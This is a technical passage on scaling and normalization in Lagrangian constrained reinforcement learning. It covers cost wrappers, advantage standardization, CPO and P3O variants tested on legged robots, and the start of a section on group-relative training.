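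A limit on the rate of unsafe steps is the same constraint as a limit on their count only if all episodes have the same length. A robot that finishes in 200 steps, 10 of them unsafe, meets a limit of 25 per episode but breaks a limit of 2.5% of steps. If it then idles safely for another 200 steps, its rate falls to 2.5% and it meets both.

Indicator costs also discard severity. Brushing a pillar and ramming it at full speed both incur a cost of 1 per step of contact, and ramming may incur a lower total cost if the robot bounces off after one step while the gentle contact lasts five. The engineer can recover some of the severity information by adding a second indicator for hard contacts with a much lower limit, say 0.01%, compared with 2.5% for any contact.

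Another option is to weight the violations. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) write traffic and safety rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid collisions", and give each rule a weight that reflects its importance. Their formal problem uses these weights to add the rule costs into a total cost and the rule limits into a total limit. The total cost then reflects severity again, but the scale problem also returns, since multiplying all the weights by 10 is the same as setting α to 10. A single total also lets a robot exceed the limit on one rule if it stays far enough below the limit on another. Their training algorithm avoids this by keeping a separate multiplier for each rule.

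### Dividing the violation by the limit

Instead of rescaling the costs, an engineer can leave them alone and change only the signal to the dual update, from J_C − d to

(J_C − d)/d.

Dividing the violation by the limit does not change the constraint or the critics. A robot with 50 unsafe steps under a limit of 25 has a relative violation of (50 − 25)/25 = 1. Logging each unsafe step as a cost of 10 raises the limit to 250, and the relative violation is (500 − 250)/250, still 1. With η = 0.035, λ rises by 0.035 in both cases. Adam's first step is also 0.035, but the relative violation has the added benefit of shrinking as the cost approaches the limit.

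Dividing the violation by the limit, like using Adam, removes only one of the two factors of α. With raw advantages, the effective dual step is αη/d, where d is the limit in raw units. Dividing every cost by the limit, which makes the new limit 1, also shrinks the cost advantages that λ multiplies. At d = 25, this slows μ by a factor of 625, compared with 25 when only the violation is divided.

The relative violation still differs greatly between tasks. OmniSafe's benchmark uses a limit of 25 on all fourteen tasks, but the unconstrained PPO policies ended with a cost of about 56 on the goal task and 958 on the running task, which are relative violations of 1.2 and 37. With the constraint, PPO-Lagrangian finished below the limit on five of the six speed tasks, at costs between 3 and 14, and above it on five of the eight navigation tasks, though with a large spread between runs. Because the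 limit is the same for every task, dividing the violation by it would have the same effect as dividing η by 25 under the plain rule, and almost no effect under Adam.

Dividing by the limit works poorly when the limit is close to zero. With the same η, the multiplier moves 250 times faster at d = 0.1 than at d = 25, and at d = 0 the relative violation is undefined. A small limit also amplifies noise. If the cost is averaged over 20 episodes, one extra unsafe step raises the average by 0.05, which changes the relative violation by 0.002 under a limit of 25 and by 0.5 under a limit of 0.1. An engineer who wants to forbid a behavior almost entirely can instead divide by a fixed reference such as the episode length, which again gives a rate.

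For moderate limits, the extra speed may even help. In the sweeps by Spoor and colleagues, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raised λ⋆ by a factor of 1.3 to 3, and dividing by the limit makes the multiplier move 2.5 times faster over the same change.

### Running normalization

A running normalizer estimates the mean and standard deviation of a signal during training and uses them to rescale each new value. The version in OmniSafe (2023) adds the new value to its statistics, subtracts the mean, and divides by the standard deviation or 0.01, whichever is larger. It weights all past steps equally, and so does the update code in Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments.

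If costs are 0 or 1 and a share p of steps is unsafe, the mean cost is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

| Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Standard deviation | Safe step becomes | Unsafe step becomes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.218 | −0.23 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 25 | 0.156 | −0.16 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0.032 | −0.03 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

λ multiplies the difference in normalized cost between a safe and an unsafe step. If λ stays constant, the penalty for an unsafe step becomes seven times larger as the robot improves from 50 unsafe steps per 1,000 to 1. Keeping the penalty the same would require λ to fall. Weighting all past steps equally slows this drift but ties the scale to old behavior. After a million steps at 50 unsafe steps per 1,000 and another million at 1 per 1,000, the difference is 6.3 rather than 31.6. An algorithm that stores normalized costs and reuses old data also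 trains its critic on different costs for identical events.

Normalizing rewards can also make λ⋆ drift. If the standard deviation of the reward triples as a robot learns to run, λ⋆ falls to a third of its earlier value, and a multiplier that was correct becomes three times as large as it should be. SafePO's developers found that normalizing observations consistently improved results but normalizing rewards did not, most noticeably on the Hopper and Walker2d speed tasks. They don't explain why, and a drifting λ⋆ is only one possible cause. Their example wrapper normalizes observations but not rewards or costs.

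#### Normalized costs and raw limits

The more serious error is to compare the normalized cost with the raw limit. Suppose the robot has 50 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, so the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.218. The normalized episode cost is (J_C − 50)/0.218, and requiring it to be at most 25 allows

J_C ≤ 50 + 25 × 0.218 ≈ 55.

The robot already meets this limit, so λ stays at zero. Any robot that behaves the same way throughout training would meet it, because the mean is computed from its own costs, so its normalized episode cost averages zero. The constraint now only stops the robot from becoming much worse than it has been so far.

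If the normalizer divides without subtracting the mean, the constraint becomes far too strict instead. The robot is then allowed only 25 × 0.218, or about 5, unsafe steps per episode. As it becomes safer, the standard deviation falls and the allowance shrinks further. Once the statistics match the robot's current behavior, the allowance settles where 1,000p = 25√(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.6 unsafe steps per episode rather than 25.

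OmniSafe's cost wrapper passes the normalized cost to training and keeps the raw cost for logging, and its on-policy adapter sums the raw costs to get the episode cost. A dual update that uses this logged episode cost compares a raw cost with a raw limit, so it enforces the right constraint. The penalty still drifts, because the critics and the policy train on the normalized cost.

#### Episode length, floors and clipping

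Subtracting the mean from each step's cost is harmless if all episodes have the same length, since it removes the same total from each. Otherwise it rewards the robot for staying in the episode, because each safe step's cost drops from zero to a negative number. With a mean of 0.05, an episode of 200 steps with 10 unsafe ones has a centered cost of 10 − 10 = 0, while an episode of 1,000 steps with 30 unsafe ones has 30 − 50 = −20. The longer episode has the lower centered cost although it has three times as many unsafe steps. Roy and colleagues describe the general effect, in which bonuses can make an agent delay the end of an episode and penalties can make it seek the end.

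Centering can also damage the reward. If a robot receives −1 per step until it reaches its goal, the mean is −1 and the centered reward is always 0, so reaching the goal sooner no longer increases its return. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean avoids these effects.

OmniSafe's normalizer uses a floor of 0.01 on the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, but this makes the result depend on the units again. If an engineer logs each unsafe step as 0.001, the standard deviation is about 0.0002, so the code divides by 0.01 instead. An unsafe step then counts 0.1 more than a safe one, rather than 4.6 more, which makes the penalty 46 times too weak.

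Clipping affects the opposite end of the range. OmniSafe clips normalized values at ±1,000,000, which almost never matters, but a general-purpose normalizer in MALib, another reinforcement learning library, clips at ±10 by default. Suppose a robot touches a pillar on 5% of steps, at a cost of 1, and hits a person on one step in 10,000, at a cost of 100. The mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation is about 1.02, so hitting a person has a normalized cost of 98, which clipping reduces to 10. The robot then learns to treat hitting a person as about 10 times as bad as touching a pillar, instead of 100 times. If the logged cost is also recorded after clipping, nobody watching the cost curve would notice the reduction.

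Clipping also affects indicator costs once they become rare. When fewer than about 1% of steps are unsafe, the cost of a single unsafe step exceeds 10 standard deviations, so the cap stops the penalty from growing as unsafe steps become rarer. This unintentionally limits the drift in the table above.

The code may also rescale after the wrapper, because an engineer can turn on OmniSafe's advantage switches together with the wrappers. Fully standardizing the advantages would cancel most of the wrapper's effect on the policy step, but the cost switch only subtracts the mean, so the wrapper's scaling factor remains.

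### Normalizing only the critic's targets

If the only problem is that a critic has to learn inconvenient numbers, the engineer can normalize its training targets and convert its outputs back before anything else uses them. PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the best-known method of this kind. The network outputs a normalized value n(s), and the code computes the actual value as

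V(s) = σ·n(s) + m,

where m and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the targets. For a target G, the network trains towards (G − m)/σ.

When the statistics change to m′ and σ′, every value would jump, even though the network has learned nothing new. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights w and bias b of the last layer at the same moment:

w′ = σw/σ′  and  b′ = (σb + m − m′)/σ′.

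For example, suppose m = 2.5 and σ = 1, and the network outputs 0.5 for some state, which represents a value of 1 × 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. If the statistics change to m′ = 10 and σ′ = 5, the adjusted layer outputs −1.4 for that state, which still represents a value of 5 × (−1.4) + 10 = 3.

Advantages computed from the converted values keep their original units, so the constraint, the equivalent multiplier and the effective dual step don't change. Subtracting the mean is harmless here even when episode lengths vary, because the code adds it back. Because the original units are kept, the method also doesn't correct a badly scaled penalty. If an engineer logs each unsafe step as 10, adding PopArt to both critics still leaves the full factor of α².

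Skipping the step of converting the critics' outputs back to raw units reintroduces a scale factor. Algorithms based on soft actor-critic use these outputs to train the policy to increase Q_R − λQ_C. If both outputs stay normalized, the policy instead increases Q_R/σ_R − λQ_C/σ_C, where σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of the critics' targets. This is equivalent to using a multiplier of λσ_R/σ_C, which changes whenever the estimate of either standard deviation changes. Leaving out the mean doesn't affect the policy update, because the mean is the same for all actions. Training the critic requires both the mean and the standard deviation, because the target adds a raw cost to the predicted value of the next state, which must therefore be in raw units too.

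### Per-step, episodic and discounted cost

Even without a normalizer, the measured cost and the limit can be in different units. The table is for 1,000-step episodes with unsafe steps spread evenly.

| Cost measured as | Reading for 50 unsafe steps | Limit that means 25 unsafe steps | Unsafe steps allowed if the limit stays at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode total | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Average per step | 0.05 | 0.025 | All 1,000 |
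| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.995 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 126 |

The opposite mistake is to compare an episode's total cost with a limit of 0.025, which allows only one unsafe step in 40 episodes. λ then rises almost continuously, making the task look impossible.

Papers can leave it unclear whether a cost limit applies to each step or to the whole episode. Zhang, Yu and colleagues define J_C as a discounted average per step, but they measure it as the average cost per episode. In a driving simulator, their stricter variant had a limit of 0.02, an average episodic cost of 0.25 and episodes of about 700 steps. If the limit applies to the episode, the cost was more than 12 times the limit. If it applies to each step, the limit was equivalent to about 14 per episode, and the cost was far below it. Anyone reusing that limit has to check the code to see which reading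 is correct.

A conversion factor is exact only if the unsafe steps are spread evenly. With γ = 0.99, a robot that makes 50 unsafe steps has a discounted cost of 39.5 if they come at the start of an episode and 0.003 if they come at the end. The first case violates a limit of 2.5 on the discounted sum and the second satisfies it, although both have the same episode total. Roy and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the cost over the batch for the constraint, with equal weight on every step. They still trained the critics with a discount factor below 1 for numerical stability.

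With this combination, λ rises whenever the real constraint is broken, but the policy learns which actions to avoid from a critic that discounts future costs. At γ = 0.99, a cost 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its size. If a robot's early choices lead to hazards 500 steps later, λ can grow for a long time before the policy learns to make different ones.

#### When the critic's estimate is wrong

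Some algorithms estimate the episode cost with the cost critic so that they don't have to wait for complete episodes. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, found that this did not work for robots that see through a camera. Their method, Safe SLAC, learns a compact model of the environment from images and trains a reward critic and a cost critic on it. When they updated λ from the cost critic's average prediction over stored states, as earlier work had done, the critic was too biased for the robots to learn safe policies, and established techniques for reducing the bias did not help. They attributed the bias to the camera's limited view, the reuse of old data and the critic's one-step training targets.

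A constant bias harms the dual update much more than the policy. Suppose a critic with γ = 0.99 overestimates the future cost by 2 in every state. The error cancels when the policy compares actions, so their ranking doesn't change. But when a robot's true discounted cost is at the limit of 2.5, the dual update uses an estimate of 4.5 and keeps raising λ. The estimate meets the limit only if the robot reduces its true cost to 0.5, or about 5 unsafe steps per episode instead of 25.

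Hogewind and colleagues therefore updated λ from the actual, undiscounted cost of each training episode, with a limit of 25. They kept the critic, which had a discount factor of 0.995, for the policy step. Safe SLAC reached a safe policy on nearly all of the six Safety Gym tasks. Converting the limit to discounted units would have been awkward because the robots performed each action for two steps and the code added the two costs together. This leaves the episode total unchanged, but the discount applies once per pair of steps, so 25 evenly spread unsafe steps have a discounted sum of about 9 rather than 5.

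Using real episode costs requires enough complete episodes. OmniSafe's adapter logs an episode's cost only if the episode ends before data collection stops. With a single environment and 1,000-step episodes, OmniSafe's longer benchmark runs complete 20 episodes in each iteration of 20,000 steps. Its shorter runs complete two in each iteration of 2,048 steps, and the adapter never logs the cost of the remaining 48 steps.

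Updating the multiplier with a raw signal also makes the right dual learning rate depend on that signal's scale. Safe SLAC ended slightly over the limit on only one task, which used a four-legged robot. Hogewind and colleagues tripled the multiplier's learning rate there from 0.000002 to 0.000006, which made the robot safer but lowered its return. Their list of hyperparameters gives the default rate as 0.0002, a hundred times the 0.000002 in the text. They did not use Adam for the multiplier. If they used plain gradient ascent, a violation of 25 would add 0.00005 to λ per update at the lower rate and 0.005 at the higher one.

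## Standardizing reward and cost advantages separately

A wrapper changes the costs before any other code uses them, so it can change the constraint. Standardizing the advantages happens later, after the critics have trained on raw rewards and costs, and the dual update can still compare the raw episode cost with the raw limit. Standardization changes only the policy update, including how strongly it penalizes an unsafe step.

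### Four treatments of one batch

Write m_R and m_C for the batch means of the two advantages. The policy step can combine them in four ways:

- Both raw: A_R − λA_C.
- Reward standardized, cost only centered: (A_R − m_R)/σ_R − λ(A_C − m_C).
- Both standardized: (A_R − m_R)/σ_R − λ(A_C − m_C)/σ_C.
- Combined, then standardized: compute A_R − λA_C, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation.

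In each expression, μ is the weight on A_C after rescaling so that A_R has a weight of 1. The means can be ignored because adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change the expected gradient.

Suppose the four actions from the first section, with reward advantages of −4, 2, 4 and 10 and σ_R = 5, have cost advantages of −1, 3, −1 and 3. Then m_C = 1 and σ_C = 2. Let λ = 3.

| Treatment | μ | μ here | μ if costs are logged ×10 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
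|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raw | λ | 3 | 30 | −1 | −7 | 7 | 1 |
| Reward standardized, cost centered | λσ_R | 15 | 150 | 4.6 | −6.2 | 6.2 | −4.6 |
| Both standardized | λσ_R/σ_C | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.6 | −3.2 | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| Combined, then standardized | λ | 3 | 30 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Action 4 earns the most reward, 7 units above the batch average, but its cost is also 2 units above average, so it gains 3.5 units of reward per extra unit of cost. Training makes it more probable when μ is 3 and less probable when μ is 7.5 or 15. The data and λ are the same in every row, so if two engineers both report λ = 3, one may be training a robot to take action 4 more often and the other to take it less often.

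Standardizing the combined advantage divides everything by 5 and leaves μ unchanged. It steadies the size of the policy step but does not protect against a change of units. When the rewards in a batch hardly vary, the combined advantage is almost entirely −λA_C, with a standard deviation of about λσ_C. Dividing by that standard deviation cancels λ, so multipliers of 0.01 and 100 produce nearly the same update.

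*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses this choice most explicitly, and favors standardizing before combining when the code normalizes within groups of samples. The cancellation appears in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), where a language model earns a reward for correct answers minus a penalty for long ones. If the rewards are spread evenly between 1 minus the penalty weight and 1, the shortest correct answer has a normalized advantage of √3 for any penalty weight. In the paper's ablation, normalizing the advantages rapidly shortened the answers and lowered accuracy.

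### Why the constrained optimum survives

Standardizing both advantages changes the price at a given λ, but it doesn't change which policies training can settle on. If the whole batch shares one σ_R and one σ_C, the expected policy update follows

∇J_R/σ_R − λ∇J_C/σ_C = (1/σ_R) · (∇J_R − λ(σ_R/σ_C)∇J_C).

At the constrained optimum, the KKT conditions give ∇J_R = μ⋆∇J_C. The bracket is therefore zero when

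λ = μ⋆σ_C/σ_R,

with both standard deviations measured at the optimal policy. If the limit binds, J_C equals d and the dual update leaves λ there. If it doesn't bind, μ⋆ and λ are both zero. The argument also runs backwards: wherever both updates stop, the policy satisfies the KKT conditions with λσ_R/σ_C as its multiplier. Standardization therefore neither removes stationary points nor adds any. If μ⋆ were 3 in the example batch, λ would settle at 1.2. For PPO, this describes the first gradient step on each batch, before clipping has any effect.

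This works only if the dual update uses the raw cost. Standardized cost advantages average zero for every policy, so they don't show whether the robot is over its cost limit.

λ also has to be free to reach μ⋆σ_C/σ_R, which rules out most fixed values and some caps. Leaving the cap out may cost little. In their experiments on robots with speed limits, Zhang, Vuong and Ross found that removing the cap lowered performance by an average of 0.3% compared with the best cap, which was 2.

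Finally, every sample has to share the same two standard deviations. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) instead standardizes each time step of the episode separately. Suppose an engineer did this to both reward and cost, and σ_R/σ_C was 1 early in the episode and 4 late. A unit of cost would count four times as much relative to reward late in the episode as it did early, and in general no λ would make the constrained optimum a stationary point.

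Standardizing within each minibatch, the small subset of a batch used for one gradient step, causes the same problem at random. If 1% of steps are unsafe, 53% of 64-step minibatches contain no unsafe steps, so σ_C and the effective weight on the cost advantage swing from one gradient step to the next.

Whether training reaches a stationary point depends partly on the dual step, which is effectively ησ_R/σ_C when both advantages are standardized and the violation is left raw. This helps the robot on the hazardous floor, because the penalty on a typical action now matches the reward after two updates, at λ = 1, instead of after 35. λ keeps rising afterwards because most of the unsafe steps remain unavoidable.

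### Drift in the equivalent multiplier

A fixed λ does not give a fixed trade-off once the code standardizes both advantages. Between two updates, μ changes by approximately

Δμ = (σ_R/σ_C) · Δλ + λ · Δ(σ_R/σ_C).

The first term is the dual update. The second is present even if λ never moves.

Suppose the robot in the example has settled at λ = 1.2 and μ = 3. As it learns the task better, σ_R doubles to 10, and as it becomes safer, σ_C halves to 1. Together, these changes raise μ to 12. If the shadow price is still 3, λ has to fall to 0.3. Under the plain rule with η = 0.035, that drop takes about 26 units of total slack, such as five updates with the robot about five unsafe steps below its limit. During those updates, the robot gives up reward that the limit would have allowed.

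For rare unsafe steps that each cost 1, σ_C is roughly proportional to the square root of their frequency. Halving the frequency therefore raises μ by about 41% at constant λ and σ_R, which can push the frequency down further. For example, a robot might have 50 unsafe steps per episode, with μ and the shadow price both at 1. If it drifts down to 25 unsafe steps, μ rises to 1.41. If the shadow price there is only 1.2, the penalty for an unsafe step exceeds the reward lost by avoiding it, so the robot keeps cutting its cost until the shadow price catches up with μ. If it drifts upwards instead, μ falls and each unsafe step is penalized less. A fixed multiplier on raw advantages has no such feedback. An adaptive λ counteracts the feedback, but only as fast as the dual update allows.

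### Rare violations

The same square root causes trouble within a single batch. Let a share p of steps be unsafe at a cost of 1, and suppose the cost critic predicts the same value in every state. If each cost counts only for the step on which it occurs, an unsafe step has a cost advantage of 1 − p. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), as in a running normalizer, so the standardized advantage of an unsafe step is

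√((1 − p)/p) ≈ 1/√p.

This is about 10 at p = 0.01 and 100 at p = 0.0001. Most code uses generalized advantage estimation, which also credits each cost to earlier steps, with a weight that shrinks by about 6% per step at a discount factor of 0.99 and the common estimator setting of 0.95. This makes σ_C about 2.9 times larger and lowers the two values to about 3.4 and 34, but they still grow as 1/√p. The estimator's setting therefore also affects μ. OmniSafe has separate settings for reward and cost, and in this example changing the cost setting from 0.95 to 0 would raise the weight on each raw cost advantage by a factor of 2.9.

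An advantage of 100 can dominate a minibatch of 64 samples. The other 63 advantages are around 1 in size with mixed signs, so their sum is typically about 8 in magnitude. PPO doesn't prevent this, because it clips the change in an action's probability, not the advantage.

Standardization does more harm when a batch contains no violations. At p = 0.0001, a batch of 20,000 steps contains two unsafe steps on average, but about 14% of batches contain none. The cost advantages in those batches consist only of errors in the critic's predictions. If the errors are typically 0.001, they would be harmless without standardization, but standardization divides them by 0.001 and gives them the same overall influence as real violations. The policy then learns to avoid states where the critic overestimated the cost.

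How much this matters depends on the limit. With 25 unsafe steps allowed in 1,000, a robot near its limit has p = 0.025, so the standardized value is at most about 6 and empty batches almost never occur. An empty batch would lower λ by 0.875 under the plain dual update. With a limit of zero, empty batches are the goal, and λ can't fall because the violation is never negative.

Experiments with language models support the concern about small denominators, though they standardized only reward advantages. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), batch standardization stretched the small advantages left near the end of training over a large and growing range. Removing it gave a comparable training reward and better results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition used for validation. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that centering alone was more stable than full standardization when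 rewards were nearly all the same, and that either worked when rewards varied more. Rare costs resemble the case of nearly identical rewards, but neither paper tested them.

### Floors and running estimates

The simplest remedy is to divide the centered cost advantages by max(σ_C, f), where f is a fixed floor. When σ_C is below f, the cost advantages are only centered and multiplied by the constant 1/f, so the weight on cost no longer depends on σ_C. With f = 0.01, critic errors of 0.001 in a batch with no costs become about 0.1 instead of 1.

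Like the floor in OmniSafe's cost normalizer, f is in units of cost, so it has to change when those units do. It can be set from the limit. With an indicator cost and 25 unsafe steps allowed in 1,000, σ_C at the limit is about √0.025, or 0.16, if each cost counts only for its own step. Using 0.16 as the floor keeps μ from rising further once the robot is below its limit, which also stops the feedback described above.

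*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization* makes its floor proportional to the mean return, so that standardized advantages remain bounded as the spread of returns shrinks. This makes them independent of the return's units and suits returns that stay well above zero. It would work poorly for rare costs, because when p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the mean cost falls by a factor of 100 but σ_C only by a factor of 10, so the floor shrinks faster than the denominator it is meant to keep from becoming too small.

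A running estimate averages σ_C over many batches, for example by keeping 99% of the old variance and adding 1% of the new one. A single empty batch lowers this estimate by only about 0.5%. The running estimate also slows the drift in μ, giving the dual update time to respond. It still needs a floor, since it falls by a factor of ten after about 460 empty batches in a row. As long as the estimate settles, neither remedy moves the constrained optimum, because the scale factors are still positive and shared by the whole batch.

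### What the libraries do

In OmniSafe's on-policy buffer, the reward switch centers the reward advantages and divides them by their standard deviation plus 1e-8, while the cost switch only centers the cost advantages. Both switches are off by default. The code computes the standard deviation of the cost advantages along with their mean, then discards it. But the OmniSafe documentation describes the cost switch as applying "the same trick" as the reward switch.

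| Reward switch | Cost switch | μ |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | λ |
| Off | On | λ |
| On | Off | λσ_R |
| On | On | λσ_R |

The cost switch therefore never changes μ. An engineer who wants both advantages standardized has to add the division by the standard deviation. Copying the reward line would introduce the problem of rare violations, because adding 0.00000001 to the denominator only prevents division by zero.

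OmniSafe has a separate buffer that handles several environments at once. In this buffer, the two switches have no default, so the code that creates the buffer has to set them. The buffer joins the data from all environments before computing statistics, so every sample has the same σ_R, as the stationary-point argument requires.

Both buffers also accept a fixed penalty coefficient, which defaults to zero in the single-environment version. They multiply the cost by this coefficient and subtract the result from the reward before calculating advantages. If someone sets the coefficient to b and also trains with a multiplier and the reward switch on, the weight on cost relative to reward becomes b + λσ_R, where σ_R now includes the penalty. λ then settles at a lower value than it would without b, possibly at zero.

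OpenAI released agents alongside Safety Gym in 2019. According to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, a third-party summary of that code, the agents' version of PPO doesn't normalize observations or rewards. The summary doesn't cover cost advantages, so anyone who wants to reuse a multiplier from those agents would need to check the buffer code first.

### Methods that predict the change in cost

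PPO-Lagrangian tolerates standardized cost advantages because the violation enters only the dual update. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) also uses cost advantages to predict how much a policy change will alter the episode cost. As Zhang, Vuong and Ross write it, the new policy π′ has to satisfy

J_C(π) + E[A_C]/(1 − γ) ≤ d,

where J_C is the discounted cost and the expectation runs over the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits. All three terms are in units of cost. If the code puts standardized advantages into this formula, the predicted change is wrong by a factor of σ_C.

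Suppose a robot has a discounted cost of 5, a limit of 2.5 and γ = 0.99. The new policy needs an average cost advantage of −0.025 to meet the limit. If σ_C is 0.2 and the code uses standardized advantages, the update targets a standardized average of −0.025, which is a raw average of −0.005. CPO predicts a cost of 2.5, but the actual cost falls only to 4.5. Each update closes about a fifth of the remaining gap, so after ten updates about 11% of the violation is left.

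The direction of the error depends on the units. If the engineer logs each unsafe step as 10, the cost is 50, the limit is 25 and σ_C is 2. The code now requires a reduction of 50 when 25 is enough. CPO also limits how far each update can change the policy, so there may be no permitted update that satisfies the constraint. In that case, CPO switches to a recovery step that only reduces cost. When the cost is at the limit, the required change is zero and the factor has no effect, so the error is hard to spot from the final results. Below the limit, CPO's estimate of how far the cost can rise is wrong by the same factor.

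Penalty methods can contain the same prediction. Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O), in the form given by *CSPO* (2026), maximizes

E[A_R] − κ · max{0, E[A_C] + (1 − γ)(J_C − d)}.

The weight κ is fixed, and the penalty is zero when the predicted cost is within the limit. *CSPO* restates the result that the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained problem whenever κ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. κ therefore only has to be large enough, unlike a fixed multiplier in a Lagrangian, which has to be exactly right.

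Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, worked out how to standardize the cost advantages in such a method. Replacing A_C with m_C + σ_CÃ_C, where Ã_C is the standardized advantage, and dividing by σ_C turns the expression inside the penalty into

E[Ã_C] + ((1 − γ)(J_C − d) + m_C)/σ_C.

If m_C = 0 in the example with σ_C = 0.2, the second term is 0.025/0.2 = 0.125. Without the division it would be 0.025, and the penalty would switch off after a fifth of the necessary improvement. Standardizing both advantages also means κ has to be at least μ⋆σ_C/σ_R, rather than the μ⋆/σ_R required when only the reward advantage is standardized, which is much larger when σ_C is small.

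### Tests on legged robots

Lee and colleagues tested their correction in simulation, on a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands on flat ground without any joint moving faster than 6 radians per second. They compared five algorithms:

- P3O.
- PPO-Lagrangian.
- IPO, whose penalty grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit.
- CRPO, which alternates between improving reward and reducing cost.
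- FOCOPS, the method of Zhang, Vuong and Ross.

The researchers ran all five algorithms with both advantages standardized. They also ran P3O in its original form, with standardized reward advantages and raw cost advantages. The prefix N marks the rewritten versions of P3O and IPO. The researchers tried five settings for each algorithm except N-P3O, which they ran only once, with κ = 1.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violations per episode |
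|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | 24.96 | 533.44 |
| P3O, κ = 1 | 25.23 | 61.84 |
| P3O, κ = 10 | 25.19 | 5.16 |
| P3O, κ = 30 | 24.88 | 2.95 |
| P3O, κ = 60 | 24.71 | 1.28 |
| P3O, κ = 120 | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| N-P3O, κ = 1 | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, selected setting | 23.68 | 0.99 |
| N-IPO, selected setting | 24.67 | 1.33 |
| CRPO, selected setting | 22.28 | 0.96 |
| FOCOPS, selected setting | 22.65 | 15.82 |

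At κ = 1, standardizing the cost advantages cut violations from 61.84 to 0.49 per episode. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because κ = 1 is a far weaker penalty in P3O than in N-P3O. With κ = 120, P3O earned the same reward as N-P3O, and the difference in violations (0.96 ± 1.35 for P3O, 0.49 ± 0.88 for N-P3O) was small relative to the spread. A factor of 120 would correspond to a σ_C of about 0.008, which is plausible for such rare violations. Standardization therefore helped mainly by removing the need to search for κ.

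Lee and colleagues argue that, with standardization, κ = 1 weights reward and cost equally on any task. Their other results show that equal weighting can put far too much weight on cost. They passed the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian through the softplus function, ln(1 + e^x), to keep it positive, so a listed starting value of 0 presumably meant a weight of 0.69. The run with that starting value earned a reward of only 1.69. A fixed weight of about 0.47 earned 1.81, while one of about 0.20 earned 25.05 with 4.42 violations. FOCOPS showed a similar drop in reward between fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.25.

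N-P3O probably still worked at κ = 1 because its penalty can drop to zero during a policy update. If 0.1% of steps are unsafe and each cost counts only for its own step, the violation term is about 0.03, so the penalty disappears once the average standardized cost advantage has improved by that much. PPO-Lagrangian keeps penalizing cost for the rest of the update. The cost limit of zero made this worse because, as the researchers note, it lets the multipliers of PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS rise but never fall.

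An additional experiment comes closer to a direct test of independence from scale. Lee and colleagues ran N-P3O at κ = 1 with four cost functions in different units:

| Cost per step | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if any joint is too fast | 24.15 | 0.53 |
| Number of joints that are too fast | 24.12 | 0.54 |
| Total excess speed | 24.23 | 0.83 |
| Total squared excess speed | 24.71 | 2.77 |

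The same κ worked for all four costs, although the squared cost allowed more violations. Squaring gives large excesses much more weight than small ones. Standardization removes the cost's units but preserves this weighting, so the robot exceeded the speed limit more often but by less.

The researchers also found that their cost critic was unreliable when violations were rare. It often predicted negative costs, which are impossible here, so they added a softplus function to its output. In a test with a limit on joint torque, this cut violations from 0.28 to 0.05 per episode, while the reward fell from 73.12 to 72.83. They also found that enforcing constraints from the start could make training settle too early on a poor policy, and they described a schedule that raises κ from 0.1 to 0.2 over roughly the first 1,700 iterations.

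Lee and colleagues chose N-P3O for their tests on a real robot with wheeled legs and compared it with PPO trained on fixed penalties. N-P3O broke the joint speed and torque limits less often. The two policies differed in their whole treatment of constraints, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of standardization.

Later work on humanoid robots has used both approaches. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) adopts N-P3O, including the division of the violation by σ_C. *ECO* (2026), on energy-efficient walking, compares P3O, PPO-Lagrangian, IPO and CRPO. P3O with κ = 1 and PPO-Lagrangian both needed little tuning and kept violations low, and the researchers chose PPO-Lagrangian because it converged faster and more stably. The P3O objective printed in *ECO* uses the raw violation and no standardized cost advantage, so the result isn't evidence against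 N-P3O. The PPO-Lagrangian runs started at λ = 0 with a dual learning rate of 0.001, the same values listed for the run in which Lee and colleagues' robot failed to learn. If *ECO* applies λ directly, without a softplus function, its penalty started at zero rather than 0.69.

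## Normalization in group-relative training with constraints

The legged robots in the previous section trained with critics, and one standard deviation could be used for a whole batch. Engineers who train language models often drop the critic, because it has to be a second network about as large as the policy. The most common replacement is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO standardizes scores within small groups of outputs, so each group has its own standard deviation. If the code also learns a multiplier, the order in which it standardizes and combines rewards and costs can determine whether the multiplier works at all.

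### Advantages without a critic

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G outputs, typically 4 to 16. The code scores each output and computes

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over that group alone. Every token of output i receives the same advantage A_i. The policy step then uses PPO's clipped objective, usually with an extra term that keeps the policy close to a reference model.

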